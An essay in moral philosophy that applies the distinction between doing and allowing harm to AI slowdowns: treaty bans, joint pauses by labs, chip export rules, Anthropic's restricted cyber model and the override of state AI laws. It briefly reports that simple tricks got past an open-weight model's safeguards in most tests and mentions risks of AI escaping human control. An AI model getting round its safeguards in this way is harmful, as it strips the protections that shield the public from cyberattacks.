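If the man has a 90% chance of being killed, the case is almost the same as one in which he is sure to die. Anyone who thinks the driver may not kill one person to save five will probably say that he may not drive, and that you may stop him. If the chance is 1%, it seems that the driver may go, as carefully as he can. If you then block the road, you prevent a legitimate rescue and leave five people to drown in order to spare one man a small risk. Someone who thinks no number of rescues can justify a killing might want to forbid even this, but would then have to forbid all ambulance driving too, because it also risks killing someone.

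The 10% case is harder. Blocking the road is right on this view only if killing is more than 50 times as hard to justify as letting die, and defenders of the doctrine have not agreed on a number. Some people would reject the multiplication and say that nobody may knowingly impose a one-in-ten chance of death on a stranger. That limit is reasonable for most purposes, but less obviously so when five people will otherwise certainly die.

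Superintelligence may endanger more people than it could rescue. Suppose a ban lasts ten years, after which developers can build superintelligence safely. The ban would let at most about 620 million people die, assuming superintelligence would have prevented every death in those years. Without the ban, about eight billion people would be in danger. If killing counts the same as letting die, a risk of about 8% that superintelligence kills everyone is enough to outweigh the deaths it would prevent. If killing counts ten times as much, a risk below 1% is enough. The estimate changes if the ban is permanent, because everyone alive today would then lose the possible cures, as in Bostrom's model.

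This defence does not justify stopping harmless rescuers. If a new medical model could not escape human control or help anyone make a weapon, banning it would need some other justification. The draft treaty might ban such a model anyway, because the treaty limits computation, which is only a rough guide to danger. Some caution is justified because it is hard to predict what a model will be able to do. But that gives less reason to make a plainly harmless medical model wait for a two-thirds vote, since patients may die before the vote.

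How you stop the rescuer also matters. You may put a barrier across the road, but not push a second bystander in front of the car. The draft treaty cites countries' right of self-defence to justify attacks on data centres. But self-defence most clearly permits force against someone who threatens you, and a cleaner in the building threatens nobody. Sanctions or the seizure of chips would be easier to defend if they could stop the project in time.

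### When the people in danger are the people to be saved

The driver endangers one man to save five others, but superintelligence might save Rosa or kill her, and the same is true of nearly everyone else alive.

Suppose everyone in a town has a disease that will kill them within a few years. A doctor can treat the water supply with a medicine that has a 90% chance of curing them all and a 10% chance of killing them all. Unlike the man in the road, nobody in the town would be dying for someone else's benefit, and everyone's life expectancy would rise. It still seems wrong for the doctor to treat the water without asking the townspeople. Quinn's point that people need a real say over their own bodies is a reason to ask them even if they stand to gain.

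If delay would kill an unconscious patient, surgeons may operate without asking her, provided they have good reason to think she would agree. AI developers cannot use this excuse, because most of the people they would endanger are awake and able to answer, and there is little sign that they would agree. Hardin reports a poll by the Future of Life Institute in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for the ban and polled only one country, so the result is weak evidence of what people worldwide think, but it certainly does not show that they consent.

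The people who would gain are also not exactly the same as the people in danger. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have more reason than others to want superintelligence soon. Suppose it would either kill everyone at once or give each person 20 extra years. Someone with five years left gains on average if the risk of death is below 80%, while someone with 60 years left gains only if it is below 25%. At a risk of 50%, developers who went ahead would endanger the young against their interests for the sake of the old, which is much closer to running over the man in the road.

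A patient can accept the risk of an experimental drug for herself alone, but nobody can accept the risk of superintelligence that way. Building it would endanger people who have refused the risk, while banning it would take away a chance that others wanted. The doctrine of doing and allowing gives more protection to those who refuse, because they object to what developers would do to them, whereas the others are asking for help that would endanger people without their agreement. A single objector still cannot forbid every risk, however small, because then nobody could drive an ambulance. But the comparison with ambulances is fair only if the risk of human extinction is very low.

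Häggström's majority is a compromise between ignoring objectors and giving each a veto. Sixty patients cannot consent to surgery on forty others, but a town can sometimes decide fairly to build a railway even though some residents vote against it and trains occasionally kill people. The Statement on Superintelligence similarly calls for strong public support, as well as scientific agreement, before the prohibition ends. The draft treaty gives public support no formal role. A majority of the agency's council could raise the limits on training, but every member country would have to agree to change the treaty's basic purpose. A single government could therefore keep the ban in force for all the others, even if nearly everyone in the world wanted to end it.

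## Between a firm's choice and a state's order: agreements among developers and chip export controls

A treaty that every country obeys would be hard to get, and companies and governments have meanwhile turned to less drastic measures. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI companies hold back together, and the United States tightened its rules on who may use American AI chips. An agreement among companies goes further than restraint by a single firm. Under a ban on selling chips, foreign laboratories can still work with whatever else they can get.

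### Labs that would hold back together

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. But they also write, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, that AI is already helping to find treatments for diseases and that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, under the proposal, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

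They suggested defining the limits by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that perplexity doesn't capture what models learn through reinforcement learning, such as how to solve scientific problems and write code. He also thinks that labs could easily game the measure, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. If so, a lab could stay within the limit and still build the kind of model that Altman and Brockman want to prevent.

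As Kaplan describes it, each lab would adopt the limits individually. A lab that reached a limit and waited would be withholding its own model, as Anthropic did when it delayed pretraining. If that model would have led to Rosa's cure, the lab allows her death, even if it waits only because its rivals are waiting.

But when labs hold back together, each also gives the others a reason to stop. If a passer-by pays a lifeguard to go home and a swimmer drowns, the passer-by has used no force and the lifeguard could have refused, but this is still much worse than failing to swim out oneself. A lab that promises to wait if its rival waits may look a little like the passer-by. The main difference is that the lab offers its own delay instead of money. OpenAI argues, according to Constantin, that without shared rules cautious labs will fall behind, and that its own pause in September came "at a real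 competitive cost". If fear of falling behind is all that keeps a rival from waiting, the promise removes that fear and lets the rival act on its own view of the danger. The comparison with bribery is fairer if the rival is confident that its model is safe and stops only in return for someone else's delay.

Whether a promise is enough depends partly on how much each side fears a disaster. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study two states that could race to build superintelligence, but much the same reasoning applies to companies. They give a safe victory a value of 1 and assume that racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe. In a simplified version of their model, the two states are equally strong and the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, it is sure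 to win unless there is a catastrophe, whose cost we can call *C*. Racing is then worth

0.85 − 0.15 × *C*.

This is less than 0.5 if *C* is above about 2.3, meaning that catastrophe is more than that many times as bad as victory is good. A state that believes this would rather pause as long as the other does, though it might still race if the other did, since the danger would be there anyway. Two such states need only a promise that each can check. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. On these figures, that is true only if *C* is below about 2.3, and a promise would then need a penalty to hold.

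### An agreement with penalties

AI companies have so far avoided penalties. In September 2026, six of them signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary, and Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it creates no legally binding rules.

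Suppose instead that a company signs a binding agreement to pause, then decides that its next model is safe and would lead to Rosa's cure, but its rivals get a court to hold it to the agreement. The rivals seem to have prevented a rescue, like the stranger who stops your aunt at your door when she is bringing you the money for an operation. But they may be more like a friend who stops her because she asked him that morning not to let her give any money away, whatever she said later. McMahan's account allows one person to act on behalf of another, so the friend is acting for your aunt, and you have lost her help because of her own decision. The same defence applies to the rivals, because the company agreed to the penalty in advance and received their promises in return. It fails if the company had promised Rosa the cure before it signed, because it could not sign away what it already owed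 her.

American law is much less favorable to such agreements. Antitrust law, which protects competition, hardly restricts a company that pauses by itself. But according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), courts might treat a joint pause as an agreement among competitors to limit supply, which can be illegal whatever the reason for it. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competition on price would endanger the public. The features that would make a pause work, such as checks and penalties, would also help prove that the companies had made an unlawful agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that fear of antitrust cases may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation.

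Felstead adds that if Congress ordered the same pause, the legal problem would largely disappear, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. A state order therefore raises fewer legal problems than an agreement among companies, even though it is harder to justify on Quinn's test or McMahan's. This legal difference makes sense because antitrust law guards against companies that restrict supply for their own profit, and competitors could use safety as a cover for that. A legislature at least answers to voters. But even though a legislature has the right to decide, ordering companies to pause is not a way of withholding its own help.

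### Who may use American chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent computers with the same chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts these rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or any country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is an American company.

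The rule aims to protect American security, not to slow AI everywhere, but it still slows AI for the customers it cuts off. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that suppliers and customers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule. Much of that business may have had nothing to do with medicine, but its suppliers were willing to sell.

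Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai wants to rent computers in Malaysia to look for Rosa's cure, and the Malaysian data centre tries to buy the extra chips it needs from Nvidia. If Nvidia chooses to refuse, it only allows Rosa's death, like the bartender who wouldn't lend his telephone. If Nvidia is willing to sell but the American government forbids it, the government is more like an official who forbids a willing bartender to lend his telephone, because it is stopping other people from helping and doesn't own the chips they would use.

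The government's position is weaker still when the chips are already abroad. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also covers resale and changes of use, even by people who had no part in the original export. The government can say that a Malaysian company accepted American conditions when it bought its chips, as a tenant may agree not to sublet a flat, but this doesn't justify conditions added after the sale. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Threatening to withhold more chips is milder than seizing the ones a company has, but it is still meant to stop the company from using its own property to help someone.

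Now suppose a hospital in Shanghai has paid for a year of computing in Malaysia to run a system that detects cancer, and the data centre cuts the hospital off because of the rule. This protection already belongs to the hospital and its patients, as did the heart-monitoring service that a hospital had paid for until December, so on Woollard's account the state does harm.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts computing for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, on the grounds that they do not pose the same security threat. Its official summary includes no exemption for medical research. On Hall's view, fair rules might let a state keep a dangerous resource from a rival, but that would not justify withholding it from a laboratory as harmless as an online shop.

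### The forms of slowdown in order

The table lists seven forms of slowdown, starting with those that leave the most to the helper's choice. The last column names the theories on which each form is worse than merely allowing Rosa to die of her disease. Its entries are based on the assumptions that her cure is unfinished and that McMahan's test covers unfinished help.

| Form of slowdown | Who owns what is withheld | Who would have helped Rosa | Is there force? | Worse than allowing, according to |
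|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab holds back alone | The lab | The lab | No | None |
| A lab waits if others do | Each lab | Each lab | No | None |
| Labs sign a binding agreement | Each lab | Each lab | Only against labs that signed | Quinn, if rivals enforce it |
| A chipmaker refuses to sell | The chipmaker | A lab, with the chipmaker's help | No | None |
| A state forbids its firms to sell abroad | The chipmaker, or a foreign buyer | A foreign lab, with the seller's help | Against sellers | Quinn, McMahan, Hanser |
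| A state forbids development at home | The labs | The labs | Against the labs | Quinn, McMahan, Hanser |
| Countries enforce a treaty on a state that did not sign | Foreign labs | Foreign labs | Against the foreign state, including bombing as a last resort | Quinn, McMahan, Hanser |

For McMahan and Hanser, the verdict changes from allowing harm to doing it when a state forbids a willing chipmaker to sell. Before that, whoever withholds something either owns it or, under a binding agreement, has the owner's consent. Quinn's verdict can change earlier, because getting a court order against a rival is an action, regardless of what the rival once agreed to. On Foot's test, every form of restraint allows Rosa's death, because the disease kills her. Woollard's verdict also stays the same throughout, unless the help already belongs to the patient, as in the case of the Shanghai hospital.

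The forms are not ordered by how many people would die. If a single company made all the world's advanced chips, its refusal to sell could delay cures far more than a small country's ban on research. The last three forms also differ in ways these theories do not account for. A domestic developer can vote against a ban and challenge it in court, while a laboratory in a country that rejected the treaty has no say in it.

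### Could a ban be a country's own restraint?

Governments often speak as if a country were a single agent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) calls the chips "sensitive American technology", although private companies own them. If a country is one agent, a ban on AI research looks like Anthropic's delay on a larger scale. The citizens, including developers, were going to provide AI, and they decide through their government to wait. McMahan's account gives this view some support, because a nurse who unplugs a hospital's respirator on the hospital's instructions withdraws the hospital's aid, although she did not pay for the machine.

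A fishing village owns a lifeboat. In a storm the villagers vote not to launch it because its crew would probably drown, and the sailors on a sinking ship die. The village has withheld its own help. But Ines, who voted to launch, wants to go in her own boat, so the village council chains it to the quay. The council may have the authority to do this, but it is not acting on her behalf. A judge who fines you also has authority over you, but that does not mean you fined yourself. A developer who opposes a ban is in the same position as Ines.

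Someone could reply that AI models are not as private as Ines's boat, because developers rely on roads, power grids and publicly funded research, and train their models on text that millions of people wrote. This makes the public one of the providers, but contributing to something does not make all of it yours. Otherwise, a state that had trained the nurses could forbid people to give blood and claim to be restraining only itself.

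The idea of collective restraint works better for developers who want the ban. If seven out of ten labs ask the government to stop all ten, the ban can be self-restraint for those seven, since the government is acting on their behalf, but a prohibition for the other three, who did not want it. If each lab was equally likely to find Rosa's cure, there is a 70% chance that she lost the help of a lab that had asked for the ban, and a 30% chance that the government blocked a rescuer that opposed it.

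Patients abroad have no vote on these decisions, but that does not turn withholding help into doing harm. A village that keeps its lifeboat ashore only withholds help, even though the sailors have no vote there, because people do not need permission from those they decline to help. The lack of a vote matters when a government blocks somebody else's help and has to justify doing so. The government can tell patients at home that they had a share in the decision, but it cannot say this to patients abroad, even if the ban also protects them from dangerous AI.

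### Asking for a law that binds one's rivals

A company that holds back often wants its rivals to do the same. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing of AI models for the most serious risks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he also counts Anthropic among those who have campaigned for chip export controls. In November he outlined a law that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and presented Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards following it voluntarily.

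When Anthropic delays its own model, it withholds its own help, but when it asks Congress to slow down OpenAI, it asks the state to block OpenAI's help. Elizabeth I commanded the subordinate who carried out Mary's sentence, whereas Anthropic makes a request that legislators can refuse. Their choice therefore comes between the request and the law's effects. Hosein thinks such choices usually relieve other people of responsibility, but makes an exception for those who encourage the act. A man who urges a police officer to hold back a lifeguard shares responsibility if the officer does so. A company's share of responsibility depends on its influence, which is greater if it drafts the bill than if it answers a question at a hearing.

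A company that obeys its proposed rule before it has to gives good evidence that it is sincere. But asking for a rule that binds rivals is still not self-restraint, because the company's own compliance does not entitle it to restrain others. The request is closer to self-restraint if the rivals also want the rule. Altman and Brockman write that every leading lab should be willing to commit never to build superintelligence in a way that surrenders human control. A law that held only OpenAI and Anthropic to that commitment would mostly carry out their own wishes, but if it covered other companies too, it might stop a start-up that had never asked for it.

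Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down. A rule that slows everyone could protect its lead. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused the company of regulatory capture, or bending regulation to serve the businesses it is supposed to control. A selfish motive would not change whether the law prevents rescues, but it is a good reason for legislators to check Anthropic's account of the danger, and those of companies that oppose the rule, with people who have no stake in it.

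Anthropic's support for chip export controls is the furthest from self-restraint. The company does not sell chips, so the controls make other companies give up sales, and the laboratories that lose computing power include its competitors. Anthropic may be right to support the controls if those laboratories would use the chips dangerously. But then the justification has to be that danger, not Anthropic's willingness to slow its own work.

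## Taking away a protection: a restricted cyber model and the override of state AI laws

Rosa is already ill and needs a cure that nobody has found, whereas other people are safe now because something protects them, such as sound software or a safety law. They will be harmed only if that protection fails or someone removes it. In 2026 Anthropic withheld a powerful security tool from most of the people who could have used it for defence, while the US government was trying to override state AI safety laws. Both actions could leave people less safe than they might have been, but only the override would remove a protection people already had.

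### Who got Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and build working attacks on them by itself. Such a model can help defenders repair their systems but can also help criminals break in. Anthropic therefore gave it only to selected organisations, arguing, as Willison (2026) reports, that the software industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the first partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

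Many defenders had to wait for access. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that CISA, which helps protect American banks and power plants from cyberattacks, had no access, though some other government agencies did. The Decoder reported that, of eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, only Germany's told POLITICO it had opened talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. By 8 May, several large American banks had access, but a source told S&P Global that eurozone banks still had none.

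In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations where an attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people each. But Anthropic also accepts in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need tools like this. By November it was offering a newer version, Mythos 5.2, to vetted security teams and biologists. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the public can use the same underlying model under the name Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit risky uses.

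The partners found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Anthropic had also searched open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. It had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, so many of the fixes were still to come, but some maintainers were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to slow down. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported flaws of all kinds, found by its various models, and 629 fixes, or about one in eight.

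Some experts think the model achieved less than Anthropic suggests. The security firm VulnCheck found that Anthropic's public list contained more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, the organisations without access lost little, because they could have used a model already on sale.

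### Withholding a shield

Suppose a small hospital uses software with a serious flaw. Mythos Preview would have found it, but the hospital has no access to the model. Criminals exploit the flaw to shut down the hospital's computers, and a patient dies.

Anthropic has taken nothing from the hospital. It did not create the flaw or carry out the attack, and the hospital's only claim to the model is need. Under the tests of Foot, Quinn and Woollard, Anthropic allows the death, just as OpenAI would have allowed a death if someone had died for lack of the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. McMahan's conditions for withdrawing aid do not apply, because the hospital never had the model.

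This case differs because Anthropic gave the protection to some people and not to others. That usually helps those left out too. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser while testing the model, and everyone who installs the new version benefits. But a published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, so a hospital that is slow to install it may be in more danger than before. Anthropic is like a locksmith who warns a town that a common lock is easy to pick. Burglars may hear the warning too, but they commit the burglaries, not the locksmith. He should still give people time to change their locks before he tells everyone how to pick them, and the 90 days serve the same purpose.

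The hospital may also complain that Anthropic chose unfairly. A lifeguard with twelve life jackets and fifty swimmers has to leave some without one. If she gives the jackets to her friends, she wrongs the others, even though she is letting them drown rather than drowning them. Choosing organisations whose failure would hurt the most people is a much better rule than favouring friends, but it may not explain why large American banks got the model before large European ones.

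Anthropic could have avoided these complaints by releasing the model to everybody, but then it would have supplied criminals too. Hosein holds that someone who deliberately supplies the means for a killing shares responsibility for it. Anthropic would not have wanted criminals to use the model, but would have known that some would. By withholding it, Anthropic allows some attacks that it might have helped to stop, and avoids contributing to others. The doctrine of doing and allowing favours that choice unless the attacks it allows are much worse than those it avoids contributing to.

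### When attackers have similar models

That defence of withholding is strongest while attackers have nothing comparable, and that soon changed. In August 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, introduced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that it too can build complete cyberattacks without help, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu AI, but Britain's AI Security Institute had already estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months in 2025. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave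 of critical flaws that came to light in October as the point when the dangers began to materialise.

If criminals now attack the hospital with GLM-5.3, Anthropic is still withholding a protection rather than taking one away. A pharmacist who keeps an antidote locked up is withholding it whether the poison is rare or common. But she needs a better reason once the poison is common, because more people need the antidote. Anthropic also needs a better reason, because it withheld its model to avoid helping attackers, and release would help them less if they already have one as good.

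Some of that reason remains, because Mythos 5.2 may be better than anything attackers can download, and unskilled criminals might use it to carry out attacks they could not manage with GLM-5.3. Defenders can also download GLM-5.3, so they depend less on Anthropic than they did in April.

### A model of whom withholding delays

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns this into a mathematical model. A company has a model that could help both attackers and defenders, and can choose among four policies:

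- keep it under controlled access;
- give selected defenders a head start, then release it to everyone;
- publish the weights with safeguards, which skilled users can remove;
- publish the weights with hardly any restrictions.

If the company withholds the model, skilled attackers and ordinary defenders try to steal or build a substitute, or wait for a rival to publish one. Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of getting one at any moment. At a rate of λ per year, a group waits 1/λ years on average, and the chance that it still has none after *t* years is *e*^(−λ*t*). That is also the chance that an immediate release would have made a difference to the group by then.

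In Commey's example, λ is 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so the average wait for a substitute is about 1.05 years for attackers and 1.43 years for defenders. After one year, 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders would still have no substitute. If the model is equally useful to both, withholding it hinders defenders more than the attackers the restriction is meant to stop. The opposite is true if defenders find substitutes faster.

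It does not follow that the company should publish. Release also helps opportunistic criminals, who would hardly ever find a substitute themselves, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. A head start might seem a good compromise, but it works only if defenders put the model to use before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders do so at a rate of *m* per year and the head start lasts *T* years, the chance of this is

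*m* ÷ (*m* + λ) × (1 − *e*^(−(*m* + λ)*T*)),

where λ is the attackers' rate. In the example *m* is 2.5, so defenders need about five months on average. A head start of five months then succeeds 55% of the time, and even an endless one succeeds only 72% of the time, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first. A head start of two weeks, which is what Z.ai gave its security partners according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, succeeds 9% of the time.

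With the example's values, a head start of 1.72 years followed by release does best, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Commey also tried 2,048 other combinations of values. Release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, a head start in 31%, controlled access in 18% and nearly unrestricted release in 7%. These percentages depend on which values one considers plausible, and they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 8% of combinations with a narrower range of values and in 32% with a wider one. The model also assumes that a substitute is either good enough or useless, and that each group's success in getting one is independent of the other's, but if a rival publishes its weights, both groups get a substitute on the same day.

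For the doctrine of doing and allowing, the most important limit of Commey's calculation is that it adds up harms without regard to who does them. An attack with a published model counts the same as an attack that a withheld model would have stopped. Anyone who thinks that arming a criminal is worse than failing to stop one should give the first attack more weight, which favours withholding. The calculation is most useful for helping to estimate how much harm a company allows by withholding its model.

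### A government cuts off the supply

Anthropic also had to take models away from people who were using them. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but considered the method minor. It later restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations with the government's approval.

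Suppose the hospital was paying to use Fable 5 to check its software, and criminals broke in after the model was shut off. Like the hospital in Shanghai that lost its rented computers, it had paid for a service that the government did not provide, so the government did harm on both Woollard's account and McMahan's. The government ordered only that foreigners lose access, but it is still responsible for what happened to an American hospital if shutting off the model was the only way to obey the order at once.

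CPO Magazine reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would be among the organisations getting access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in June. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reports that ENISA learned after the order that it would get no access, while some early users kept theirs. ENISA had a better claim to the model than an organisation that merely needed it, because Anthropic had invited ENISA. The American government therefore came closer to taking something from ENISA than to leaving it without help.

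### The override of state AI laws

A law can be a barrier too. California's law on the most advanced AI models, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. If the law leads a developer to find a dangerous fault before release, it protects people much as a net does.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the commerce secretary to list them. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for Congress to override state AI laws, with exceptions such as child safety. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the federal government would need a court or Congress to do that.

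The override would speed AI up, but it raises the same question about protection as a slowdown does. Suppose California's law would have made a developer find a fault in its model. Without the law, the developer releases the model without finding the fault, and the model kills a man named Omar. Whether removing the law counts as doing harm or allowing it may depend on whether California repealed it or the federal government overrode it.

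On McMahan's account, California allows harm if it repeals its law. The state provided the protection, and the law does little unless officials read the reports and take offenders to court, so by repealing it the state withdraws help that still needed its support. The federal government does harm if it strikes the law down, because it did not provide the law. California would also do harm if the law had already made developers build a safety switch into their models and the state then ordered them to remove it. The switch needs nothing more from the state, so California would be like the factory worker who removes the seal from the pipe.

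### Can a law belong to the people it protects?

On Woollard's account, whether removing a legal protection counts as doing harm depends on whom the protection belongs to. California presumably meant its law to protect people such as Omar, so the protection seems to belong to them, as Kendall's warnings belonged to the drivers on the icy road. Omar's claim rests on a law already in force, whereas Rosa's claim to an unfinished model rests only on her need. On this account, a government that strikes down a safety law may do harm, while a government that bans research into a cure only allows it. Removing a limit on AI could then need a stronger justification than imposing one.

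If the law belongs to Omar, the federal government does harm by striking it down, but California only allows his death by repealing it. Everybody knows that a legislature may repeal its own laws, so Omar holds the protection against outsiders but not against California. This makes the law more like a loan than a gift, and California unlike the neighbour who snatches back the net he gave to the jumper. If you borrow my car, a stranger who takes it wrongs you, but I don't when I ask for it back.

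The federal government can reply that it is not an outsider, because valid federal law overrides state law under the US Constitution, and that Omar therefore had the protection only as long as Congress left it alone. Congress may have the authority to remove the law, but having authority over something is different from owning it. A court can order me to give up my car even though the court never owned it. And if the protection belonged to Omar only until someone with enough power removed it, then no legal protection could belong to the people it covers.

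A better reply is that the developer's choice comes between the override and Omar's death, as it does when a state fails to regulate. If I send a bodyguard home and a murderer then kills his client, I have not committed the murder, though I am more to blame than someone who never hired a guard. Similarly, the federal government has taken away a protection that was not its own, but another party kills Omar.

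### Which course of events is normal?

The federal government could also deny that the override takes anything away. It could argue that California's law interfered with AI companies' ordinary business, and that the override only restores the normal state of affairs. Supporters of California's law could reply that in the normal state of affairs, nobody releases a dangerous machine without testing it.

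In *Causation by Omission* (2005), the philosopher Sarah McGrath uses the idea of normality to explain when a failure to act causes something. If your neighbour promises to water your plants and forgets, his failure kills them. A stranger in another town could also have watered them, but we don't say that the stranger's failure killed them. McGrath's explanation is that it was normal for the neighbour to water them. Here "normal" means what is supposed to happen, which can differ from what usually happens. A neighbour who breaks most of his promises was still supposed to keep this one.

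McGrath's account is about causes, but Woollard uses a similar idea to distinguish doing from allowing. She counts an absence as part of the harmful sequence if it goes against what people take for granted. Whether a slowdown counts as doing or allowing harm can then depend on what we choose to treat as normal. Suppose a slowdown delays the cure that would have saved Rosa and prevents an AI accident that would have killed Omar.

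| | If continued progress is the baseline | If present safety is the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa | The slowdown takes away a cure she was going to get | The slowdown leaves her as she is, without a cure |
| Omar | The slowdown gives him a protection he would not have had | The slowdown keeps a barrier in place between him and a new danger |

The columns differ only in their descriptions. A critic of slowdowns will naturally talk about Rosa in the first column's terms, and a supporter will talk about Omar in the second column's.

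Such descriptions affect people's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease that threatens 600 people. When one option was described as saving 200 of them for certain, 72% chose it over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same option was described as 400 people dying for certain, only 22% chose it. People mind a loss more than a missed gain, and the wording changed which of the two they saw. If doing and allowing harm differ only as losses and missed gains do, that difference may also be just a matter of wording.

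Kamm has a good reply. Suppose poisonous snakes will reach a town in a few hours, and you are driving five healthy people to hospital for a medicine that will protect them. You can arrive in time only by running over a healthy man who is blocking the road. All six stand to lose lives they now have, yet you may not run him over. So the difference between killing and letting die still matters when everyone faces a loss.

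### Choosing a baseline without begging the question

How often something happens does not show that anyone is entitled to it. If burglars break into houses on a street every week, a new lock still takes nothing from them that they had a right to. The same objection applies to defending continued AI progress as the baseline because it is what usually happens, even though AI companies have released better models every few months and businesses and patients may plan on it.

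The baseline of present safety has a similar problem. Rosa is dying of a disease, so the present is not safe for her. If "safety" means only safety from AI, the baseline leaves out the deaths that critics of a slowdown care about. The present is also hard to preserve. In April 2026, few criminals could build advanced cyberattacks, but by the end of September anyone could download GLM-5.3.

Both sides could follow McGrath and ask what is supposed to happen, but they would then have to decide whether developers may expose other people to danger for the sake of future patients. If developers may do this, progress is normal and a ban interferes with it. If they may not, the ban only keeps them within their rights. The two sides disagree about whether developers may do this, so neither can use its idea of normality to prove the other wrong.

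Kamm's own baseline avoids this. Kamm compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had not intervened, except where a second cause would have produced the same harm anyway, as with the assassin Sassan. This baseline doesn't require deciding how the world ought to go, and it can differ from one agent to another. If Anthropic does nothing, there is no new model, so holding back gives Rosa nothing and takes nothing from her, while building a dangerous model would put Omar at risk. If a government does nothing, the companies carry on, so a ban takes away Rosa's chance of a cure and gives Omar a protection. The first column of the table therefore describes a state's position, and the second describes a developer's.

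This is the most defensible baseline because it does not assume that AI progress is good or bad. It does assume that people are specially responsible for what they themselves change, but defenders of the doctrine already believe that. The philosopher Camilla Colombo objects that we need an account of doing and allowing before we can say what counts as intervening. The objection is weak for a company deciding whether to train a model, since everyone can tell what doing nothing would mean. It is much stronger for governments. A federal government that does nothing leaves California's law in place, so the override is an intervention. But American government as a whole passed the law and then removed it, leaving AI companies where they were before.

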